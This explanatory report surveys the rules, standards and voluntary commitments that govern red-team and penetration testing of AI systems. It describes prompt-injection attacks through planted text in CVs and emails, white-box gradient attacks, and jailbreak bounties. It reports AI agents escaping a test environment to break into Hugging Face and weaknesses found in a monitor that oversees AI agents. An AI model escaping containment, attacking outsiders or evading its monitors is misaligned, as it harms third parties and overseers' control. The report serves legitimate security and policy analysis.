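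The criticism applies more strongly to threat-led tests. Twelve weeks in every three years is about 8% of the time, and a bank might change the model behind its assistant several times between tests. But these tests show whether a company's staff notice an intruder and respond well, which changes more slowly than its software. They aren't meant to catch every new flaw, so a bank with AI systems also needs smaller, more frequent tests.

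The ECB and the European Supervisory Authorities were mainly worried about AI as the attacker, so a bank could follow all their advice on patching and still run an AI assistant that obeys any instruction hidden in an email.

### How the Hugging Face breach changed enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, reports of similar behaviour by other companies' models followed, and one account put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands.

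Some of the action that governments and regulators took that summer came before the breach. Trump ordered the voluntary framework in June, and the European Systemic Risk Board adopted its warning the same month. Officials were already worried about what malicious users could do with models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The breach added evidence that a model could attack outsiders without anyone directing it to. Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI* lists the breach, Mythos and the UK AI Security Institute's incident as part of the threat that the July statement addressed.

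The clearest change was that officials started using powers they already had. Dempsey reports that on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, saying it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general opened an investigation and issued a subpoena on 30 September, by which time the investigation covered multiple "incidents". The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents.

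None of these officials needed a law on AI testing to act, so a company deciding how carefully to run its tests should consider its general legal liability as well as the rules that mention testing. Trump's June order also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. This gives testing firms that use AI agents another reason to get the scope in writing and keep the agents inside it.

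DORA's detailed rules already deal with a similar danger from human testers. They prohibit testers from attacking out-of-scope systems without authorisation, and require "scope and date kill switches" and the removal of any backdoors afterwards. Neither US executive order sets comparable rules for an AI company that tests its own model's hacking ability.

### The rules compared

Of the binding rules in this table, only DORA names penetration testing, and it does so for computer systems of every kind.

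| Rule | Binding? | Who it covers | Testing it names | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Was binding, now revoked | Developers of the most powerful models | Reports of AI red-teaming results | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Voluntary for developers | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Government tests of hacking ability | Order June 2026, framework August 2026 |
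| Colorado AI Act (2024 text) | A law, but testing is optional | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | "Adversarial testing or red teaming", as part of a defence | Signed 2024, start postponed to June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Mainly large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk, by methods the developer chooses | In force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, once in force | Mainly large frontier developers | Similar to California | Due January 2027 |
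| UK AI security code | No | AI developers | Red teaming, preferably by outsiders | Draft 2024, final 2025 |
| Singapore technology risk guidelines | No, but supervisors consider them | Financial institutions | Yearly penetration tests of internet-facing systems | 2021 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Yes | Providers of AI-generated media services | Periodic examination and testing of algorithms | In force 2023 |
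| DORA, yearly tests | Yes | All but the smallest EU financial firms | "Appropriate tests", with penetration testing as one example | Since January 2025 |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Yes | Selected EU financial firms | Threat-led penetration tests at least every three years | Since January 2025, detailed rules June 2025 |
| BaFin guidance on AI | No | German financial firms | Adversarial and penetration tests for AI weaknesses | In circulation by January 2026 |
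| European Systemic Risk Board warning | No | EU financial authorities and firms | Threat-led tests, in a footnote | 25 June 2026 |
| ECB letter | Supervisory request | Banks under direct ECB supervision | Resilience testing, within an action plan due 31 October | 7 July 2026 |
| European Supervisory Authorities' statement | No | EU financial firms | More frequent scans and tests | 31 July 2026 |

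## How far has the test itself been standardised?

DORA's detailed rules set how long a threat-led test lasts and how much experience the testers need, but a bank can get its attestation even if every attack succeeds. Rules on AI rarely specify even that much. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them, but leaves the details to technical standards that committees are still writing.

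A standard can require a test, explain how to carry it out, or set the result a system has to achieve. Requiring a test achieves little on its own, because a company could comply with an afternoon of informal prompting. Instructions help, but without a required result each company still decides for itself whether its product is safe enough to sell.

### The European draft for high-risk systems

For providers of high-risk systems, the most important of these documents is prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity intended to support Article 15(5) of the Act. Under the draft, the provider works out the conditions the system will run in, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then chooses safeguards against each of the Act's five threats, tests the system and documents the work.

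Clause 11 of the draft is devoted to testing. The German standards body DIN sells the draft from €149.80, according to its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A free sample includes the clause's headings, which name five kinds of test, but not its text. The examples below apply these tests to the CV-scoring software and don't come from the draft.

| Kind of test | What testers might do to the CV software |
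|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Add mislabelled CVs to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and see whose scores change |
| Adversarial | Submit CVs with hidden instructions, or with wording chosen to raise the score |
| Confidentiality | Try to extract other candidates' details or the software's own instructions |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Look for a design weakness, such as a length limit that lets a candidate push bad news out of the model's view |
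| Composite and red-team | Extract the scoring instructions first, then write a CV that exploits them |

Other headings cover the events that trigger a test, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge can decide a result by itself, because a tester who can read the scoring instructions will get around them sooner than one who has to guess. A list of triggers could specify whether the provider must retest when a supplier changes the underlying model.

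The clause's title refers to "requirements", so a provider claiming to follow the standard will probably have to do some testing. But the clause takes up less than four pages, compared with about twelve for the safeguards. The sections on exploitation testing, red-team testing and acceptance criteria all begin on the same page, as does the next clause, so the acceptance criteria can be only a few paragraphs long. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for each kind of attack, let alone for products as different as a CV scorer and a surgical robot.

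According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves its goal, but these need not be numerical. For example, "the provider has tested the system against attackers who know how the model works" is an objective criterion because an auditor can check it, but a system could meet it despite doing badly in the test.

The Act doesn't list prompt injection among its five threats, but the draft clears up the doubt this leaves by defining two kinds. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, and in indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in data that the system will process later, such as the hidden line in a CV. No heading in clause 11 mentions prompt injection, so it presumably belongs under adversarial testing.

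### Only the AI, and only where attainable

The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI. It leaves servers, passwords and ordinary software to conventional security standards, which it describes as still applicable. This keeps the document short and avoids rewriting existing rules. However, a team that followed only the draft could test the CV scorer's model thoroughly and miss an unprotected database behind it. A team that followed only NIST's control CA-8 could test the database and miss weaknesses in the model.

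Attackers can also combine the two kinds of weakness, as researchers did when they joined flaws in OpenAI's agent software to a known hijacking technique. The standard will cover such cases if "composite" testing, as defined in the final text, includes combinations of ordinary flaws with attacks on the model. If it includes only combinations of AI attacks, providers will need to arrange tests that mix the two without guidance from the standard.

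Where one of the draft's techniques is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can also use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft allows this because security techniques for AI are immature and don't all suit every kind of system. The draft defines a measure as a technical or organisational action that addresses a risk or ensures compliance, which seems broad enough to include a test.

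Suppose the CV software runs on another company's model. The software's maker might explain that it can't retrain that model to test for poisoning, so it examined the supplier's records and monitored the scores for odd patterns. That seems reasonable. A different maker might write that it couldn't find any skilled attackers, so it ran an automated scanner. This is a weaker excuse, because the draft's reasoning is about whether techniques exist for a given type of system, and skilled attackers do exist. But makers of CV software assess their own compliance, so either explanation might go unchallenged.

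### Waiting for the final text

National standards bodies held the public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18282, between May and July 2026. Germany's closed on 15 July. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, but gives no result for the enquiry.

A draft that passes its enquiry normally goes to a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC made an exception for the AI standards, hoping to have them ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee can skip that vote and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If prEN 18282 passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish the acceptance criteria much as they stood in May.

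The draft may not have passed its enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its first enquiry in January 2026. Too few national members voted for it, and it drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

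A failed enquiry delayed the committee by about five months, and legal recognition took roughly another four. If prEN 18282 comes out in January as planned and the Commission takes four months to cite it, makers of Annex III systems will have a little over half a year to apply it before their duties begin. That is enough time to commission a test, but rather little for redesigning a product that does badly in it.

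Outsiders can't easily follow the work in the meantime. ETUC notes that all ongoing standardisation projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, and the committee had only 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request bears directly on acceptance criteria, because setting an acceptable failure rate for software that sorts job applicants partly means deciding how much unfairness the public should put up with, and security engineers have no special authority to decide that.

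### The standard that ETSI has finished

ETSI, another European standards body, has already published a standard on AI security, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It grew out of the British government's voluntary code of practice. ETSI issued a version of the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, then ran the approval procedure for a full European Standard from September to December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

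In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still claim to follow the standard. These are the main provisions on testing, in which a "system operator" is an organisation that deploys or maintains an AI system.

| Provision | Who | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | **Shall** | Ensure that what they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process" |
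| 5.2.5-2 | System operators | **Shall** | Test the system before they deploy it, with help from its developers |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | **Shall** | "Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using" |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | "Use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems" |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Should | Share the findings with system operators |
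| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs don't let operators or users reverse engineer private parts of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | Should | Check that outputs don't give operators or users "unintended influence over the system" |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Should | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again |

The recommendation on independent testers specifies skill relevant to AI, which NIST's CA-8 and DORA's threat-led rules leave out. But because it is only a recommendation, a company can have the people who built the system do all the testing and still claim to follow the standard. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* (2026) describes the document as one that "strongly signals the importance of vulnerability management and security testing". This is a fair description, but HackerOne sells the services of outside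 testers, and the document doesn't oblige companies to hire them.

None of these provisions mentions penetration testing or red teaming. The closest to a test for prompt injection is the recommendation about unintended influence, but it covers only influence by operators and users, not by an intruder who plants text for the alert assistant to read. Under a separate provision, developers and operators "shall" ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks, which would include planted text, but the provision doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or how often the system may fail.

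The AI Act places its testing duties on the provider. ETSI EN 304 223 goes further in one respect by also requiring an employer that buys the CV software to test it before using it. This is sensible because the employer may connect the software to its own records and change its settings in ways the maker never tried. But some employers won't know how to test it, and the standard only recommends ("should") that the maker show them its own findings.

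EN 304 223 is voluntary and mentions the AI Act only in explanatory references. Unlike prEN 18282, it has no annex matching its contents to the Act's requirements. A company could follow it as good practice or agree to it in a contract, but shouldn't expect it to provide a presumption of conformity. ETSI refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for more detail on checking a system against the provisions.

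### International instructions for testers

European bodies are unlikely to write a separate standard on test methods soon. In September 2025 they postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause lasts until the public enquiry on the requested standards ends. More detailed instructions will probably come from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies.

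The most relevant ISO/IEC project is TS 42119-7, the part of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* on red teaming. It will cover all types of AI systems and include definitions, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, methods for planning and running the exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. The definitions alone could be useful, since customers and testers now use "red teaming" for anything from a simulated break-in to a list of forbidden keywords. A contract could cite the document instead of defining the term again.

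The project entered the work programme in April 2025. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed the whole 42119 series as under development. Part 7 will offer guidance that can help a company plan a test, but it won't require anyone to carry one out.

Singapore has proposed Part 8, on testing generative AI, which covers red teaming and benchmarking (giving different systems the same tasks and comparing their scores). SmartCitiesWorld reports that delegates discussed the proposal at a meeting in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026, and that it builds on the country's own testing toolkits. Its aims include results that other testers can reproduce and compare. That would address the complaint by Chouldechova and colleagues that researchers compare success rates they measured in different ways.

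A benchmark, however, must use the same attacks on every system, while a red team looks for attacks that nobody has tried on the system it is testing. A customer might reasonably want a benchmark to compare products before buying one and a red team to attack the chosen product in its actual setting. If either were enough to meet a standard, many companies would probably choose the benchmark, which is cheaper to repeat.

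ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems more generally. The draft European standard, prEN 18282, borrows its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, which it cited in May 2026 as a draft international standard without a publication date. A common vocabulary would at least stop two testing firms from giving the same attack different names. But prEN 18282 has no normative references (other documents a reader needs to apply it), so a provider could follow it without using ISO's guidance on threats or red teaming.

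### What testers use in the meantime

Testers who can't wait for these committees use free catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which arranges attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve. A team testing the alert assistant can pick out the techniques available to an outsider with no login, try them, and record which ones it left out and why. The team can then report its results under labels that other security teams recognise. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which help the testers suggest fixes.

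OWASP's guides are closer to a developer's daily work, describing common risks in AI applications, how to test for them and how to address them. The 2025 edition of its list of ten risks for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open collection of threats and safeguards, has also influenced formal standards. ETSI cites it under 10 of the 13 principles in EN 304 223, including the one on testing, and cites ATLAS's mitigations under five.

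These references also show why the catalogues will remain useful once the standards are finished. EN 304 223 came out in December 2025, but it cites a 2022 draft of NIST's framework and a 2023 trial version of OpenAI's safety policy. It cites the AI Exchange and ATLAS without a date, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version. Readers can therefore learn about new attacks through the standard without another vote, although they don't have to consult the references to follow it.

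A catalogue can't show how hard the testers tried. A firm could tick off prompt injection after sending the alert assistant one clumsy instruction that failed, just as it could after spending weeks writing new attacks.

| Document | Does it require a test? | Does it explain how? | Does it set a pass mark? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Probably, for those who follow it | Headings for five kinds of test | A short section on acceptance criteria | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
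| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, for those who follow it | Mostly in companion documents | No | Published December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | No, it offers guidance | Yes, for red teaming | None in its stated scope | Under development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Unsettled | Yes, for benchmarks and red teaming | Aims for comparable results | Proposal discussed April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No, it offers guidance | Mainly describes threats | No | Draft in May 2026 |
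| OWASP guides and MITRE ATLAS | No | Attacks to try and suggested fixes | No | In use and regularly updated |

### Why there is no agreed pass mark

A conventional tester can usually record a flaw as present or absent. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection, so a customer can reasonably demand that no such attack succeeds. Language models, however, may always follow planted instructions some of the time. Requiring that no attack succeeds could therefore rule out nearly every product built on one, and any other permitted success rate would need to be justified.

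The number could come from the harm that the owner will tolerate. Suppose the owner accepts a 5% chance per year of at least one successful attack and expects *n* independent attempts. The highest acceptable success rate per attempt, *p*, is then:

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/n)

With invented counts of attempts, this comes to about 0.5% for an alert assistant that faces ten a year, and about 0.0005%, or one success in every 195,000 attempts, for a public chatbot that faces 10,000. To show that the chatbot met this standard, testers would need about 584,000 failed attempts in a row. They could automate that many, but most would be slight variations on the same few ideas, so the result would be much weaker evidence than 584,000 independent attempts. A single pass mark for both products would be about a thousand times too lenient for the chatbot or too strict for the assistant.

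A success rate also depends on who is attacking. If a standard had set the maximum at 15%, the agent in CAISI's January 2025 evaluation would have passed against the best existing attack, which succeeded 11% of the time, and failed against the best new one, which succeeded 81% of the time. A provider that could choose its testers would have a reason to choose a weaker team.

Whether a model passes also depends on what counts as a successful attack. With a limit of 10%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass under the Gray Swan competition's definition of success (8.5%) but fail if every harmful action counted (about 16%). A percentage limit would therefore mean little unless the standard also defined success.

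A committee could avoid some of this by publishing a fixed set of attacks and one way of scoring them. The results would be comparable, at least for a while. But developers would build defences against those attacks, and a new variation could still get through, as happened to NVISO's chatbot team. A fixed set works better as a minimum, because a product that falls for old, public attacks isn't ready for sale. Products that resist them still need testing against new ones.

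### What could take its place

European rules so far let the provider choose the test thresholds. Article 9 of the AI Act requires thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires objective criteria without giving acceptable levels. The provider knows the product best, but it also wants to sell it. Letting it choose the thresholds is easier to defend if somebody else reviews the choice, but for CV software that review need not happen before the sale.

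A standard could also build on Allahbakhsh and colleagues' view that a given attack success rate is more serious in a system with more authority. It could group systems into bands by authority, with stricter limits for those that can spend money or affect somebody's job. Somebody would still have to choose the limit for each band, and weak attackers and different ways of counting would still be problems.

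ETUC reports that ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, was in its final ballot until 27 April 2026. A common method could stop a provider from presenting 50 failed attacks as proof that only 1% of attacks succeed, but it can't determine whether 1% is low enough.

Another option is to standardise the effort instead of the result, as DORA does with its 12 weeks of attacks and rules on testers' experience. An AI standard could specify the testers' skills, the time they get, what they know about the system and how many separate techniques they try. The provider would report whatever the testers found, and the customer or regulator would decide whether to accept it. This would stop companies from passing by hiring weak attackers, but a customer with no security staff would still struggle to interpret the report.

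The owner may not have to set a tolerable failure rate for the worst outcomes. If ordinary software requires an analyst's approval before a serious alert can be downgraded, testers can demand that no downgrade bypasses that check, as they would for any conventional access control. The owner then needs a tolerable failure rate only for what the model can still influence, such as a misleading summary that persuades the analyst to approve the downgrade. That rate is harder to measure because the test has to include the analyst.

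## What have transparency demands and voluntary commitments added?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models. This was two years before the EU's duty to carry out adversarial testing took effect. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

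### What the companies promised, and what they could show

Three of the eight commitments directly concern testing. The companies promised to red-team their models for risks including biological weapons, hacking and harm to society. They also promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, and to publish reports on their models that cover the adversarial testing used to decide whether to release each one.

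The July text covered only models more powerful than any then in the industry, so a company could release a weaker model without testing it and still meet its commitment.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming had covered every kind of risk on the list. On rewarding outsiders for reports, the average was 34% and half the companies scored zero. That commitment had two indicators, offering rewards and including AI systems in an existing bounty programme, and these scores imply that only three companies met both.

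A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, and just one of the eight commitments required any disclosure. A company could have run excellent tests without disclosing them. The commitments were also worded vaguely enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already matched the commitments better. If so, those companies had partly promised what they were already doing, and the scores don't show how much extra testing the White House obtained.

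### A hacker conference and a summit

The White House also backed a public test, announcing in May 2023 that leading developers would open their models to attack at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas that August. About 2,200 people tried, in 50-minute sessions, to make eight language models misbehave. One task, extracting a credit card number that the model had been instructed to keep secret, resembled a small penetration test. Another was to get a model to make arithmetic mistakes, which can also happen without an attacker.

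The developers did take part, and the organisers published an account of the results the following year. The event was better evidence that companies would let strangers attack their models than that the models were secure. Fifty minutes is too short to develop a serious attack, and the participants were attacking chat models, not agents with email accounts or databases to misuse.

In May 2024, companies from a wider range of countries signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among the first 16. The signatories promised to conduct internal and external red teaming for severe and novel threats, and to give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks.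 About a dozen companies had done so by 2025, so outsiders at least had documents to read and criticise.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

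Companies are still making voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is more specific than a promise to red-team, because the public can at least find out whether an evaluator exists.

### What reaches the customer

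Most people learn about these tests from a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and test results. Business customers also send suppliers security questionnaires. Both give companies a reason to test even where no law requires it, because a supplier with nothing to report may lose the sale. The technical documentation required by Annexes IV and XI of the EU AI Act includes some of the same information, but it is meant mainly for regulators.

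A hospital that wants to buy the alert assistant might ask its supplier, "Do you carry out penetration tests on your AI systems?" A supplier that has tested only its servers might tick "yes". The hospital would learn more by asking which version the testers attacked, what access they had, how many attempts succeeded and which weaknesses remain. The system card for the underlying model won't include these details, because the model's developer never tested the assistant.

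Published evidence can also be too weak to support its conclusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small and that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A customer reading the report might not have noticed the problem.

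### From queries to weights

Testers' access to a model limits what they can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while processing an input.

| Access | What testers get | What it could add to a test of the alert assistant |
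|---|---|---|
| Black-box | They send inputs and read outputs | They plant text and see whether the assistant downgrades the incident |
| Grey-box | They see some of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token | They can tell how close a failed attack came to working |
| White-box | They see the weights and activations, and can retrain the model | They can calculate attacks instead of guessing them |
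| Outside-the-box | They see code, documentation, training data, deployment details and earlier test results | They can read the assistant's instructions and aim at known weak points |

The first argument against relying on queries alone is that there are far too many possible inputs to search. Testers have to guess which ones matter, so even after many attacks fail, one they never tried could still succeed.

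Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter in front of the alert assistant blocks the phrases testers usually try, the assistant may look secure even though the model behind the filter would follow the same instruction if it were worded differently.

White-box testers can search more systematically. They can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would push the output towards the failure they want, and use them to improve an attack. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. But the method still finds working attacks that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

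White-box tests can be realistic even when outside attackers can't see the target model's weights. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who calculated them on an open model, whose weights anybody could download, and then tried them on the closed ones. An outsider who can only send queries to the target may therefore use attacks that took white-box access to another model to build.

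*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with queries. It holds that auditors need at least black-box access, because this gives them concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, whatever is inside it, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

Whether queries alone are enough for a penetration test depends on the threat model. They may be enough to check whether a casual customer can talk a shop's chatbot into a refund, but not to support a claim that the chatbot would resist a well-funded team with months to work on it. Many organizations can't give testers white-box access, because the weights belong to the company that supplies their model. The owner of the alert assistant can still hand over its instructions, tool permissions and logs, which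 would save the testers a lot of guesswork without exposing the weights.

### Secrecy and security

Model developers have more to lose, because if the weights leak, a competitor gets an expensive product for free and criminals get a copy whose safeguards they can remove. Casper and colleagues take this risk seriously but think developers can manage it. An auditor could run white-box methods remotely, through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

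None of this fully protects developers' secrets. Some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. But developers already trust employees with the same secrets, even though those employees may leave for a competitor.

Anthropic has since tried something close to the second option. In October 2026 it announced it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. This is far more access than queries provide, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily, and most customers of a testing firm will never get anything similar.

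### Who gets to see the findings

Before signing a contract, buyers want to know what testers found, and the public has an interest in the test results for systems that screen job applicants or protect hospitals. But a report that explains how to hijack the alert assistant also helps intruders until the owner fixes the problem.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Other companies could then copy defences that work, and independent scientists could form their own views. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is nearly impossible when both publish only "risk is low". Cotra accepts some limits on what investigators publish. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

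Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The security concern usually weakens once a flaw is fixed, but the commercial one can last as long as the company has competitors, and it protects the company more than the public.

In conventional security, coordinated vulnerability disclosure means that the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the supplier time to fix it, and then publishes. This works less well for AI. A supplier may never completely fix prompt injection, so the weakness could remain after the deadline. Telling one supplier can also leave others exposed, as when OpenAI patched a data-extraction flaw that later turned up in Google's models. A sensible compromise is to publish the attack's type, conditions and success rate, but withhold its exact text while it still works.

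ETSI's voluntary standard, EN 304 223, requires part of this process. As HackerOne explains, developers and operators must publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities and what will happen to the reports. The standard also calls for contingency plans for models that are difficult to update.

### Bounties and the right to look

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI's first programme, in April 2023, covered its software but excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered rewards for certain jailbreaks. A bounty can attract people with ideas that a hired team lacks, but it can't replace an agreed test because it doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine a particular part of the system.

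Independent researchers take a legal risk when they attack an AI system without the kind of contract that authorises a hired tester to do so. They may violate the terms of service, lose their accounts and, in the worst case, face a lawsuit. According to Wang and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that company policies on independent testing were unclear and uneven, and argued that they discourage people from reporting flaws.

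Longpre's group proposed a safe harbour, meaning a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In 2025 a larger group that included Longpre also proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way of passing reports to every affected developer, which would help when an attack works on several companies' models.

Adoption has been piecemeal. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety researchers from the ban on bypassing technical protections. In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt, and adopted it for its own systems. HackerOne also advises companies to put safe harbour language in the disclosure policies that EN 304 223 requires, but doesn't present this language as part of the standard. A researcher still has to check each company's terms before starting,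 and one company's promise doesn't bind another whose model or data the attack involves.

### What the unpublished pages changed

A company that won't publish its evidence can let outsiders read it privately and report what they think. Anthropic did this with its August 2026 risk report. The public version disclosed gaps in the system that monitors the company's AI agents but left out the specific weaknesses, to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking that system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched.

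Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of that section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause it. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

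The private material therefore changed the reason for the verdict but not the verdict itself. Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much. This matters more as models improve, because they lose the protection that limited ability provides.

METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this time the company did redact some material. The public version of the August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and a figure above two was considered plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic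 risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

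## Who is qualified to test an AI system, and who checks the testers?

Readers can judge METR by its public record. Most firms that sell AI penetration tests have no such record, and a customer with no security staff can't easily tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Buyers of conventional penetration tests had the same problem twenty years ago. Exams for testers, an industry body and a government scheme now help them, but most of that help predates AI testing.

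### How penetration testing became a profession

Payment card companies created part of the steady demand for penetration testing. Since 2004 their security standard, PCI DSS, has required many businesses that handle card data to run a penetration test at least once a year and after major changes. The requirement comes from contracts rather than law, but a shop that wants to take cards has little choice. The tester must be qualified and independent of the people who run the system, though the standard doesn't require a particular certificate. The rule also brought testing firms customers who mainly wanted to pass and had little reason to pay extra for a more thorough test.

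CREST, a non-profit industry body founded in Britain in 2006, gave buyers a way to distinguish between testing firms. It examines individual testers, vets the companies that employ them, holds its members to a code of conduct and hears complaints. A customer who suspects that an expensive "penetration test" was only an automated scan can therefore complain to CREST as well as to the firm that sold it.

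The British government is a more demanding buyer. Its CHECK scheme is mandatory for public-sector systems that hold classified data, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025). The Cyber Scheme explains that, to join, a testing firm needs a qualified team leader, two recent test reports by that person, and a security certificate for the systems that store its customers' data. Its testers also need government security clearance.

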